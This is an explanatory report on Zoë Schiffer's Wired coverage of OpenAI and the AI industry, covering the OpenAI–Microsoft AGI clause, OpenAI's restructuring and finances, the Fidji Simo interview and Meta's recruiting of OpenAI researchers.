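# Zoë Schiffer's Wired coverage of OpenAI, AI labs and the AI business

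## Who is Zoë Schiffer, and what does she do at Wired?

Zoë Schiffer (born 1992) is an American technology journalist. In January 2025 she became director of business and industry at Wired, Condé Nast's technology magazine, which put her in charge of the business desk's reporters and editors, who cover technology companies. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its competitors are among the desk's main subjects. Schiffer writes only some of these stories herself. Before Wired she was managing editor of the newsletter Platformer and wrote *Extremely Hardcore*, a book about Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter.

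Katie Drummond, Wired's global editorial director, announced Schiffer's appointment in a memo to staff on 31 October 2024. Roush (2024), in *Wired hires Schiffer as director of business and industry*, reproduced the memo the same day on Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism. Schiffer would report to Brian Barrett, the executive editor, join the newsroom's leadership team and lead business staff in the US and the UK. Wired's audience heard from her before January because she cohosted Uncanny Valley, a podcast Wired launched on the day of the memo.

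It is uncertain whether Schiffer still runs the business desk in December 2026. The latest dated evidence that she did is a memo from 27 April 2026, in which Barrett told staff that a new senior business editor, Sophie Kleeman, would report to Schiffer (reproduced in Roush, *Wired hires editors from Business Insider, Bloomberg*, 2026). On 11 November, *Wired hires Bloomberg's Greenfield as senior director* (Roush, 2026) reported that Rebecca Greenfield, a senior editor at Bloomberg News, would oversee Wired's business coverage, which sounds a lot like Schiffer's job. The article does not mention Schiffer, and no report of her leaving or changing roles has surfaced. Greenfield could be her successor, her new superior (a senior director presumably outranks a director) or a second editor who shares the work.

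### Before Wired

Before she wrote about the tech industry, Schiffer worked in it, first as a content manager at a startup and later as a UX writer (someone who writes the text on an app's buttons, menus and warnings) at Uber, according to Ahmed in *Schiffer departs The Verge for NBC tech investigations team*. She freelanced, took a master's degree in journalism at Stanford, and in 2019 joined the technology site The Verge to cover labour. Her coverage of Silicon Valley often concerned salaried office staff who were unhappy with their employers and had begun to organise.

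Her best-known story there, published in December 2019, was about working conditions at Away, a luggage company. It drew on employees' accounts and on messages the chief executive, Steph Korey, had sent them on Slack, a workplace chat program. Korey apologised for the messages and stepped down within days. She returned as co-chief executive a few weeks later and told The New York Times that inaccurate reporting had sped up a change of leadership the company already had in mind.

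Schiffer then reported on Apple employees' objections to working conditions and the company's secrecy. Apple employees rarely spoke to the press, but they talked to one another on Slack, and in 2021 she obtained a letter in which a group of them argued against the company's return-to-office plan. She left for NBC News late that year, returned to The Verge two months later, and moved to Platformer in 2022.

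Platformer was then a very small newsletter founded by Casey Newton, another former Verge journalist. After Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, it became one of the main sources of news from inside the company. Schiffer later said it was gaining "literally thousands of new subscribers every single month" from writing about Musk. She wrote a cover story on the takeover for New York magazine in January 2023 with Newton and Alex Heath, then at The Verge, and her book followed in February 2024. Its title comes from an email in which Musk told Twitter's staff to commit to "extremely hardcore" work or take severance.

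At Wired, Schiffer still treats employees as her main sources and internal messages as her main documents. In 2025, Wired published a story under her byline about a memo that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had sent to staff about Meta's recruiting. It is the same type of story as her reporting on Away. This approach works well for finding out how a workplace feels and what executives tell their own people. It probably works less well for contracts and finances, since few employees see the papers, and it is biased toward people with a grievance, who are more likely to talk. Interviews with executives have the opposite bias. For *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, published in Time in August 2026, Heath (2026) drew on extensive interviews with the company's leaders, who could choose what to tell him.

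### The desk

Wired was breaking news about OpenAI before Schiffer arrived. Tom Simonite, a previous senior editor for business coverage, helped reporters reveal that OpenAI had signed a letter of intent to buy chips from a company that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed, according to Talking Biz News' *Washington Post hires Simonite as tech companies editor*.

Schiffer did not choose all of her team. Barrett announced the hiring of Louise Matsakis as senior business editor on 26 September 2024, five weeks before Drummond announced Schiffer's, as Roush reported in *Matsakis returns to Wired as a senior editor* (2024). Matsakis started on 11 November. She had covered AI and China's technology industry at the news startup Semafor, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Louise Victoria Matsakis*.

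Kylie Robison was the desk's first dedicated hire for the AI companies under Schiffer. She came from The Verge on 28 April 2025 as a senior correspondent reporting to Schiffer. In his memo, included in Roush (2025), *Wired hires Robison as senior correspondent*, Barrett promised a newsletter of scoops about OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others. He also described how Wired divided the subject: Will Knight wrote about where AI was heading, Kate Knibbs about copyright and Reece Rogers about consumer uses, while Robison would report on what happened inside the companies. She stayed five months, and by 30 September she was writing on her own site, according to Roush (2025), *Senior correspondent Robison departs Wired*.

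Maxwell Zeff began covering the business of AI on 17 November 2025. He came from TechCrunch, a site that covers startups, and Barrett praised his record of scoops in a memo that Roush published in *Wired hires features editor, AI reporter* (2025). Kleeman came from Business Insider on 11 May 2026 to join Matsakis as a second senior editor. Roush reported in *Wired hires Taylor as senior writer* (2026) that Kate Taylor, an investigative reporter who had also worked at Business Insider, joined on 1 July to cover AI's effects on employment. Wired's London office lost seven journalists at the end of 2025, and the senior business editor's job there was among the roles affected.

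The byline on a Wired article names the people who reported and wrote it. Schiffer did the reporting for stories that carry only her name. When she shares a byline, readers cannot tell which writer had the source or the document. Stories that carry only Zeff's or Robison's name are theirs, even though Schiffer led the desk. An editor may have suggested the idea, demanded a second source or cut a doubtful claim, but the published article rarely shows that work. Schiffer's title is good evidence that she was responsible for the desk in general, but not that she edited a particular piece. On the podcast, too, a host can discuss a colleague's scoop at length without having reported any of it.

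### Subscribers and scoops

Wired has a commercial reason to want stories that nobody else has. Drummond told the trade publication Press Gazette that a "sustainable and growing subscription business is the future of Wired" and that she did not want the magazine to depend on things she could not control, such as advertising (Tobitt, 2026, *Wired pulls plug on UK print edition*). A Wired spokesperson told Tobitt that the magazine had added more than 200,000 paying subscribers in 2025. The total had passed 500,000 by June 2026 (Tobitt, 2026, *Wired launching forum-style app as added subscriber benefit*).

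Casual readership, by contrast, has fallen. The site had 14.5 million visits in February 2026, down 32% from a year earlier, according to estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb. Drummond attributes part of the decline to changes in Google's search, which now often answers a question with an AI-written summary above the links. She has responded by building an audience that comes to Wired directly, through newsletters and, from September 2026, an app for its most loyal readers (Roush, 2026, *Wired launches a new global app*).

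Schiffer's slogan for the newsroom is "Story Zero", by which she means "telling stories before anyone knows there's a story to tell". In science or culture that can mean spotting a trend early, while in politics, security and business it means getting scoops. "We need to be first way more often," she told Tobitt. She listed the AI talent wars, in which companies bid for one another's researchers, among the subjects that had brought in subscribers. She didn't say what share came from that subject, and the biggest gains she described came from reporting on the Trump administration.

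A desk with these incentives will tend to publish as soon as it has one solid piece of a story, and it will find conflict easier to sell than routine. Readers therefore have reason to check what a given scoop covers, but little reason to think it false. Some critics also say that Wired has abandoned its old optimism about technology. Drummond flatly rejects that complaint in a New York Times profile, which Roush summarised in *How Drummond has remade Wired* (2026). Wired also has a commercial incentive to avoid conflict with OpenAI, because its parent company, Condé Nast, signed a multi-year agreement in August 2024 that lets OpenAI display articles from its magazines, including Wired, in ChatGPT.

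### Memos, unnamed sources and denials

Most of what is public about Schiffer's desk comes from memos that Drummond and Barrett wrote for colleagues. The memos are excellent evidence of what a manager told staff on a given day, such as Schiffer's title or the name of her boss. They are weaker evidence that each recruit is as brilliant as Barrett suggests, because hiring memos always praise the recruit. They also can't show what happened afterwards. Barrett's plans for Robison in April 2025 were presumably sincere, but Robison had left by the autumn.

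A leaked memo from an AI company deserves the same treatment. If an executive writes that the company is reviewing everyone's pay, a reader knows that the executive said so and wanted staff to believe it, but needs another source to know whether anyone's pay went up. Executives at closely watched companies also know that their messages may leak and can write with outsiders in mind. The person who leaks a message chooses which one the reporter sees, and may leave out a reply that changed its meaning.

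Reporters usually know an anonymous source's name and job, and they normally have to satisfy an editor that the source is in a position to know. The reporter and source agree on how the article describes the source. "A person familiar with the matter" may have sat in the meeting or heard about it from someone else. A second source strengthens the claim only if they did not learn it from the first. Employees of AI companies have ordinary reasons to stay unnamed, including confidentiality agreements and pay that comes largely in company shares, so a request for anonymity does not count against them. The type of claim does matter, because some claims are easier to check than others. An unnamed source's claim that a researcher has resigned will soon be confirmed or refuted, but a source who says why the researcher resigned may be guessing, and later events may never show whether the explanation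 is right.

Company replies need equally close reading. A spokesperson's denial of a specific fact (no such offer, no such meeting) carries weight because a later document or lawsuit could prove it false, but it doesn't settle the matter. A spokesperson who objects to how a story "characterises" events has often left the facts undisputed, much as Korey did at Away. A refusal to comment isn't evidence either way, because companies refuse to comment on both true and false stories.

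### The companies on the beat

Altman, Musk and a group of researchers and engineers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of humanity rather than of shareholders. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Musk left the board in 2018. Training large models turned out to cost far more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. The arm capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times the original stake for the earliest investors.

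Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and many billions more later. It also supplied the data centres where OpenAI trained and ran its models. In return, it could use OpenAI's technology in its own products, subject to a clause that limited its access once OpenAI declared AGI. For years OpenAI could not easily have operated without Microsoft, whose influence became obvious in November 2023. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, nearly all of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back in charge within five days. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A nonprofit foundation oversees it.

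OpenAI's main rivals are the other frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021. Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta created a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025 and staffed it partly with researchers from competitors. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and two years later it bought X, formerly Twitter, so the company Schiffer had written a book about became part of an AI business on her new beat. Many people at these firms have worked together before, and some have worked at three or four of them. That makes them expensive to keep, and a reporter with good contacts at one lab may hear a fair amount about the others.

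## What did the coverage show about OpenAI's structure and finances?

The business desk's most revealing story about OpenAI's structure was *OpenAI's Unreleased AGI Paper Could Complicate Microsoft Negotiations* (June 2025), which carries only Kylie Robison's byline. Robison set out the terms of the clause that limited Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology after AGI. She also reported on an unreleased OpenAI research paper, which some of her sources said the company had held back partly because it could have made the clause harder to use.

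### The AGI clause

The AGI clause in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft began as a limit on what OpenAI was selling. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Anything it built after reaching AGI would stay outside the deal, so somebody had to decide when AGI had arrived. The programmer Willison (2026) traced the clause's wording through OpenAI's public statements, starting with the 2019 announcement, in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

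By 2025 OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained two tests for AGI, according to Robison's sources. Under the first, OpenAI's board could declare, without Microsoft's approval, that the company had built AGI as its charter defines it. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, would then lose access to the AGI technology and any revenue from it, but would keep its rights to everything OpenAI had developed earlier.

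The second test, "sufficient AGI", dated from 2023. A system passed if it could generate a set amount of profit, and for this test Microsoft had to approve OpenAI's claim. Willison quotes a December 2024 report in The Information, a technology business publication, that put the amount at about $100 billion, the most that OpenAI's earliest investors could earn under their capped returns. Because a system needed only the ability to make that much, OpenAI could have based its claim on a forecast, and Microsoft could have disputed it by citing actual profits.

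The two reports differ slightly. The Information reported that AGI would count as achieved "only when" a system could make the required profit, which seems to mean that the profit test had replaced the charter's definition. Robison reported that both tests applied and that the board kept a power Microsoft could not block. The terms OpenAI announced in October 2025 support her version, because they added outside verification of an AGI declaration, which suggests that the board could previously make one on its own.

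The board's power to declare AGI was probably more useful as a threat than in use. A declaration would almost certainly have started a lawsuit. But OpenAI wanted to restructure and needed Microsoft's consent, while Microsoft wanted to keep its access after AGI. As long as Microsoft couldn't be sure what the board would do, OpenAI had bargaining power.

### The unpublished paper

"Five Levels of General AI Capabilities" was an attempt by people at OpenAI to sort AI systems by what they can do. The September 2024 version that Robison saw placed many of OpenAI's models at the first level, where a system uses language fluently and handles a wide range of tasks about as well as a beginner. Some models were approaching the second level, which covers work that might take a trained expert an hour. The paper avoided a single definition of AGI on the grounds that the term is too vague and too binary.

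If the board had declared AGI in 2025, Microsoft could have cited a paper in which OpenAI's own staff had recently placed the company's models near the bottom of a five-step scale. The board would then have had to explain how the models had climbed so far so fast. The paper's objection to a single definition of AGI would also have weakened the board's case, because a contract that changes both companies' rights on the day AGI arrives only works if there is such a day. Without the paper, the main yardstick was one sentence in OpenAI's charter, which the board got to interpret.

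This argument has limits. If the models had risen quickly to the top of the scale, a standard published in advance would have made a declaration more believable. OpenAI's levels were also already public, since Bloomberg had reported in July 2024 that the company had shown its staff a five-step scale, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an organisation. Microsoft's lawyers could have cited that report, although a finished paper with OpenAI's name on it would have been more useful to them.

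Robison's sources disagreed about why the paper never appeared. Some said the Microsoft negotiations were a reason, and another said the work fell short of OpenAI's technical standards. OpenAI denied withholding the ideas to protect its relationship with Microsoft. It described the five levels as an early attempt to classify AI capabilities, not a scientific research paper, which is consistent with the technical explanation.

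Robison had seen a draft, so the paper's existence and contents are well established, but the motive for holding it back is not. Both explanations may be true, since a manager who doubted the paper's rigour would shelve it more readily if publishing it also carried a commercial cost. Publishing it today would not settle the question of motive. OpenAI no longer has the clause as a reason to hold the paper back, but a scale from 2024 is also badly out of date.

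### The recapitalisation and the end of the clause

In December 2024, OpenAI announced its first restructuring plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Fortune (2025) reported the following May that former employees and charities had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block it. OpenAI revised the plan that month. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit's board would keep control. Altman conceded that raising money might be easier for a "fully normal company".

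OpenAI's board chair announced on 28 October 2025 that the recapitalisation was complete (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held equity worth about $130 billion and would receive more if the company reached a valuation milestone. Microsoft held 27%, slightly more than the Foundation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. The Foundation owns only about a quarter of the company but controls it through the right to appoint and remove its directors.

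Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the company's reasons for the new structure at an event that week, recorded in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025). He said that AI research had turned out to need far more computing power than the founders expected, and that the new structure made it easier to raise the money. Joshua Achiam, then head of mission alignment, stressed that the nonprofit board's safety and security committee still has the final say on releases and safety standards, and that its members may consider only the mission when they decide. Kwon added that they act as directors of a nonprofit, so their legal duty is to its purpose.

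Some of OpenAI's critics partly agreed. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) credited the two attorneys general with extracting 20 concessions, and called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The concession the group valued most requires the corporation's directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders in decisions about safety and security. In many other decisions, such as what to charge, whether to sell advertising or how many data centres to pay for, directors normally have to weigh the mission against shareholders' interests. It is not obvious where a commercial decision becomes a safety decision.

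The October deal also ended the board's sole power over the AGI clause. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first.

On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it still had not changed. On 27 April they announced new terms. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to other companies too. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI did not put it so bluntly, but it is hard to see what effect the clause could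 still have once neither the payments nor the licence depended on AGI.

OpenAI gave up the clause in two stages, in exchange for its restructuring in October and the freedom to license its technology to Microsoft's competitors in April. This fits Robison's report that the clause mattered in the negotiations, but it doesn't explain why the paper went unpublished.

Schiffer appears to have played a small part in covering the restructuring. The clearest comment under her name is a joke at the start of a November 2025 interview. She wrote that OpenAI was already a nonprofit in charge of a for-profit that had become a public benefit corporation, and now it had two CEOs as well.

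### The interview with Fidji Simo

The second CEO was Fidji Simo, who had run the Facebook app at Meta and then the grocery delivery company Instacart. She became OpenAI's CEO of Applications in August 2025. In *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Plans to Make ChatGPT Way More Useful*, Schiffer (2025) wrote that Simo reported to Altman, who managed research and computing power. Simo managed everything else, including ChatGPT and nearly every part of the company that might make money. She said OpenAI had grown from a research lab into a product company, which "requires a different muscle".

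Most of the piece is an edited conversation, so it mainly records what Simo, an executive, wanted to say. Schiffer also reported that Simo was working from home in Los Angeles because of a chronic illness, and employees confirmed Simo's claim that she answered messages within minutes. Unnamed sources told Schiffer that Simo would eventually decide how to introduce advertising to the free version of ChatGPT.

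Schiffer asked how OpenAI, which was losing billions of dollars a year, could become profitable. Simo pointed to the size of the market. She argued that wealthy people have always had helpers, and that ChatGPT could give everyone a personal shopper, travel agent, financial adviser and health coach, which many would pay a lot for. She said businesses would buy agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) for every industry and function. She gave no prices, costs or dates. Those details matter because every ChatGPT answer uses computing power that OpenAI has to pay for, so a very popular product can still lose money.

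Simo saw the shortage of computing power as the main obstacle. Schiffer raised the worry that OpenAI's data-centre deals, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, were circular. In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products, making sales look stronger than outside demand would justify. Simo replied that not investing in computing power would be much riskier. OpenAI had limited Pulse, which prepares a personal briefing from a user's calendar and chats, to Pro subscribers at launch because it lacked the chips to offer it to everyone, and she said there were ten examples like it. She also said that OpenAI's partners were sophisticated companies that knew its business well. Her answers are a reasonable defence of the scale of the deals, but they hardly address the circularity, because a sophisticated chip company may finance a customer precisely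 to sell more chips.

Simo said that people already came to ChatGPT for shopping advice and that OpenAI wanted to get that right before it considered ads. When Schiffer asked whether the company had reached the point where someone seeking advice might see a paid product, Simo said no. She argued that people often dislike the use of their data behind ads more than the ads themselves, so any advertising would have to follow a very different model from that of earlier platforms.

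In her introduction, Schiffer wrote that the question for Simo and OpenAI was "whether the mission can survive the business model". Schiffer did not ask Simo this in those words, and Simo never quite answered it. She came closest when she said that Meta had not done well at anticipating the harm its products could do, and that mental health and jobs had been her first two initiatives at OpenAI. The conflict is easy to see in Simo's own plans, though, because a health coach works better the more a user confides in it, and that is the sort of information advertisers most want.

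### What became of the plans

In January 2026 OpenAI announced a test of advertising in the United States for adults using the free version of ChatGPT or the cheapest subscription, and the first ads appeared in February. OpenAI said it would label the ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not sell users' data to advertisers. Schiffer's sources had been right about the free version. Simo's "No" may well have been accurate on the day, but OpenAI announced the test within three months.

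Simo's tenure was short. In November she told Schiffer that she had a decade or more of work ahead of her in the job. By early April 2026 her title was CEO of AGI Deployment and she was going on medical leave, with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, taking charge of products (Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI is a drama company. Will that hurt its IPO chances?*). The division of labour Schiffer described had lasted about eight months when the leave began. In July Simo announced that her recovery would take longer than expected, and she gave up the post for a part-time advisory role, according to The Next Web's *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job*. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI*, called the move a huge loss for the company.

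Not every OpenAI executive shared Simo's confidence about spending. In April, The Information reported that Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had privately questioned whether OpenAI needed to commit $600 billion over five years and whether revenue could grow fast enough to support it. Its source was a person who had spoken to Friar. According to Kahn, OpenAI replied that Friar and Altman were "fully aligned" on the importance of computing power. That does not contradict the report, since Friar could believe computing power is important and still think $600 billion is too much. The doubts predated a funding round that raised $122 billion and valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and The Information could not establish whether Friar had since changed her mind.

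OpenAI's revenue did grow during 2026. In February the company reported a run rate of $25 billion, meaning that a year of sales at the recent pace would total that much. By the end of November the figure was about $50 billion, The Wall Street Journal reported, though it had barely changed in two months. According to Axios, a widely reported figure of $70 billion in September had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Kahn had warned about this sort of difference in April, when Anthropic's run rate of $30 billion seemed to have overtaken OpenAI's.

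OpenAI's losses grew too. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. On those figures, it spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned. Simo was right that people and businesses would pay a great deal for OpenAI's products, but the company has not yet made the profit she was asked about.

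### The race to list shares

Selling shares on the stock market is one way for a company to fund this much spending. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that a recent funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, above OpenAI for the first time. OpenAI was then preparing its own filing and hoped to list in the autumn. By 9 June, The Information's podcast had covered OpenAI's filing in an episode titled *Inside OpenAI's IPO Filing, Former SpaceX Engineer on IPO* (2026).

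Schiffer discussed the IPO race on Uncanny Valley that month with Brian Barrett and Leah Feiger, Wired's director of politics and science. The news aggregator PulseAugur's listing, *AI IPO race heats up; Anthropic stock sought over cash*, names all three and classes the episode as discussion without new primary reporting. The episode mentioned that some people selling homes in San Francisco wanted Anthropic shares instead of cash. That is good evidence of how highly people there valued the shares, but not of whether either company can make a profit. In a 2025 episode that Wired called a roundup, Schiffer and Feiger had talked about an OpenAI announcement that rattled the markets and asked whether AI was a bubble.

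In late July, Schiffer remarked that most of the engineers she talked to experimented with open models, which anyone can download and run, but found the coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic far better and used them even though they cost a lot more. If that is typical, the two companies have some power to set prices, which they would need to make a profit. But her impression came from conversations in San Francisco, where people are presumably more enthusiastic than average about expensive AI tools.

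In the same episode, according to the automated transcript, Schiffer introduced herself as a contributing editor, a title that magazines usually give to people outside the full-time staff. In late April, Barrett had described her as a manager on the business desk. She probably gave up the director's post between those dates, which would make Rebecca Greenfield, whom Wired hired in November, her successor rather than her boss. Schiffer probably wasn't responsible for stories the desk published after the summer.

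Schiffer still appeared on the Uncanny Valley podcast that autumn, but others also discussed financial news on it. The notes to Wired's *Why Is Everything Breaking?* (2026) list Sophie Kleeman, the senior business editor, as Barrett and Feiger's guest on 19 November, when the podcast covered Anthropic's IPO at a reported valuation of $1.5 trillion.

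## What did it show about the contest for AI researchers?

Schiffer reported much more on the competition for researchers than on OpenAI's finances. Between January and August 2025 she wrote or co-wrote four stories about it, two of them based on messages from OpenAI's leaders to their staff. The stories show that Meta hired well-known people away from OpenAI, that OpenAI responded by revising pay, and that some recruits returned to OpenAI within weeks. They give much weaker evidence of how much money anyone received.

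### Murati's first hires

In January 2025, Schiffer reported that Mira Murati's new company, later named Thinking Machines Lab, had hired about ten people from rivals. One was Jonathan Lachman, formerly OpenAI's head of special projects. Murati had left OpenAI the previous September, saying she wanted time for "my own exploration", and within weeks she was in talks to raise more than $100 million. In February, Fortune reported that John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who had moved to Anthropic, was joining her too.

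Ten people matter more in AI than in most industries because frontier labs publish few details of how they train their best models, so the quickest way for a new company to learn is to hire someone who has done it. California, where most of these companies are based, also doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher who leaves OpenAI can usually start at a rival within days.

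### Chen's memo

Meta used the same method with far more money. On the last weekend of June 2025, Schiffer published *OpenAI Leadership Responds to Meta Offers*, based on a memo to staff from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Meta had just recruited four senior OpenAI researchers for its new superintelligence lab, and Chen wrote that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". Four others had already agreed to join Meta that week, bringing the total to eight.

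Chen told staff that he and Altman were working around the clock to talk to people who had offers. OpenAI was "recalibrating comp", or revising pay, and looking for creative ways to reward its best people. He wrote that he would fight to keep every one of them, but not if it meant being unfair to the others.

The limit is sensible as well as decent. If OpenAI had raised pay only for people with an offer from Meta, everyone else would have had a reason to get one, and loyal employees who had refused to talk to Meta would have earned less as a result. Raising everyone's pay avoids this problem but costs much more. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's stock-based pay had already grown more than fivefold in 2024, to $4.4 billion, more than its revenue that year.

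Schiffer also reported that many employees had been working 80-hour weeks and that OpenAI was about to close for a week so they could rest. Wilkins, in *Behind the Scenes, Sam Altman Is Absolutely Furious*, described the week off as a response to Meta's recruiting. The timing may have been awkward, since another research leader warned staff that Meta would use the break to press them for quick decisions while they were away from colleagues.

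The most revealing part of the memo is Chen's statement that OpenAI had become too caught up in regular product launches and short-term comparisons with competitors. An executive who wants to blame a rival's money for losing staff has no obvious reason to volunteer this unless he knows that his researchers are already complaining about it. His statement suggests that some of them were unhappy with the work as well as tempted by the pay.

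The Verge reported in August that OpenAI was giving special bonuses to about a third of its staff. The bonuses would be paid over two years, and the most sought-after researchers would get millions of dollars.

### Altman's reply to Meta

On 30 June, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, named his recruits. Altman responded in a Slack message to OpenAI's researchers, and Schiffer reported the message in *Sam Altman Slams Meta's AI Talent-Poaching Spree* (July 2025). Techmeme and the financial news service TheFly both credit her with the story.

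Altman called Meta's behaviour "somewhat distasteful" and predicted that it would cause "very deep cultural problems" there. He wrote that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", and that for OpenAI, unlike its rivals, building AGI well would always come first. He also appealed to his staff's financial interests, saying that OpenAI's shares had "much, much more upside" than Meta's. Jackson (2025), in *Sam Altman Slams Meta's Hiring Tactics as 'Distasteful'*, pointed out that this closely resembled the tactics Altman was criticising. Like Chen, Altman promised that any increase in pay would be fair and "not just for people who Meta happened to target".

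He was right that OpenAI's shares had a long way to rise. Investors valued the company at $300 billion in the spring of 2025, and its valuation nearly tripled over the next year. Part of that increase came from new investment rather than a gain on existing shares.

Altman's claim about the quality of Meta's recruits is more doubtful. In mid-June he had said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers. Two weeks later he conceded that Meta had hired "a few great people" but said it "had to go quite far down their list". The recruits included Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, and Trapit Bansal, who helped create o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Meta may well have asked other people first, and Altman said he had lost track of how many OpenAI employees Meta had tried to hire as chief scientist. But that doesn't mean the researchers it hired were weak, and OpenAI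 was soon willing to take Zhao back.

### Did Meta offer $100 million?

Altman gave the best-known number in the contest on Uncapped, his brother Jack's podcast. He said that Meta had made giant offers to "a lot of people on our team", including "$100 million signing bonuses" and even more than that in annual pay (quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman says his CEO ouster "wasn't the craziest thing"*). A signing bonus is money for agreeing to join, so Altman was describing a much more generous offer than $100 million in salary and shares over several years.

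Wired's sources at OpenAI confirmed the figure, but those at Meta disputed it. Kylie Robison, who was also covering the story for Wired, discussed it on TBPN, a technology talk show. According to TBPN Digest's *WIRED's Kylie Robison on the OpenAI AGI paper suppression* (2025), she had not verified the figure and thought the money was probably spread over several years and tied to conditions.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, answered Altman at a staff meeting on 26 June. "Sam is just being dishonest here," he said, according to *Meta says it's winning the talent war with OpenAI*, a Verge newsletter republished by Digitpatrox. Bosworth said that the big offers were for a very small number of senior leadership roles, that they were "all these different things" rather than sign-on bonuses, and that Altman was making counteroffers. He disputed the form of the payment and how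 many people could get it, but not the amount. The Batch, citing Wired, reported that Bosworth also told staff that some offers did reach $100 million in total compensation, though The Verge's quotations from the meeting don't include that statement. Six days earlier, in a CNBC interview quoted in Barron's article *AI Developers for $100 Million?*, Bosworth had called the going rate for top researchers "kind of unprecedented" in his 20-year career.

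Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, wrote that they had not received $100 million for signing and called the story "fake news". He had first-hand knowledge, but only of his own group. Two sources told Newcomer, a newsletter about startups, that Meta's offers to people with experience building generative AI ranged from $8 million over four years to $20 million a year. Four years at the higher rate would come to $80 million, without any special terms for a star researcher.

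Larger figures followed. Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models, agreed to a package worth $200 million over several years. The Batch also cites a Wired story, without naming its writer, that put the largest packages at $300 million over four years. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, called such statements false and said the company's pay had been "misrepresented all over the place". The Wall Street Journal then reported an offer of as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years to Andrew Tulloch, a cofounder of Thinking Machines Lab. Entrepreneur noted that he turned it down. Meta disputed the Journal's account too.

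Most of these totals are maximums. Much of the money is Meta stock, and according to The Batch, the grants usually depend on performance and employees may have to wait more than four years to fully own the shares. Someone who leaves early can forfeit a large part of the package. Two people could honestly describe the same offer as $100 million and as far less.

Few of the people who talked about the $100 million figure were neutral. A high number suited Altman because it made those who left OpenAI look greedy and those who stayed look principled. OpenAI researchers hoping for a raise had no reason to play it down. Bosworth was addressing employees who were getting far less, and he assured the newest of them that their pay was "right where it should be".

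Meta very probably offered a few people total pay packages worth more than $100 million each. Bosworth's denial doesn't rule that out, and Pang's reported deal is well above that amount. Nobody has shown that Meta offered anyone $100 million just for signing, and Altman's "a lot of people" was probably an exaggeration.

### Three resignations at Meta

Some recruits soon left Meta's new lab. In *Researchers Are Already Leaving Meta's New Superintelligence Lab* (August 2025), Schiffer and Will Knight reported three resignations. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight returned to OpenAI after less than a month. The third, Rishabh Agarwal, had joined Meta in April, before the lab existed, and wrote on X that he "felt the pull to take on a different kind of risk".

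Meta replied that it was normal for some people to decide to stay in their current job during intense recruiting. The explanation fits Verma, who completed Meta's onboarding but never turned up for his first day, according to the Financial Times report *Zuckerberg's AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* (Murphy, Criddle and Hammond, 2025). It doesn't fit Ethan Knight, who had started work, or Agarwal, who had been there for months.

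Three people were a very small part of the division, which included Meta's older research group, a product team, an infrastructure team and TBD Lab, the small unit where Zuckerberg had put his star recruits. Meta told The Verge that Ethan Knight was the only one of the three in TBD Lab. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) dismissed this as hair-splitting, but the distinction matters in judging whether the recruiting drive had failed. The Batch had counted at least 16 scientists and engineers hired from other companies, ten of them from OpenAI, and by August The Wall Street Journal put the number of recruits above 50. Losing one or two of them was embarrassing but hardly a mass departure. Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division that October, but spared TBD Lab.

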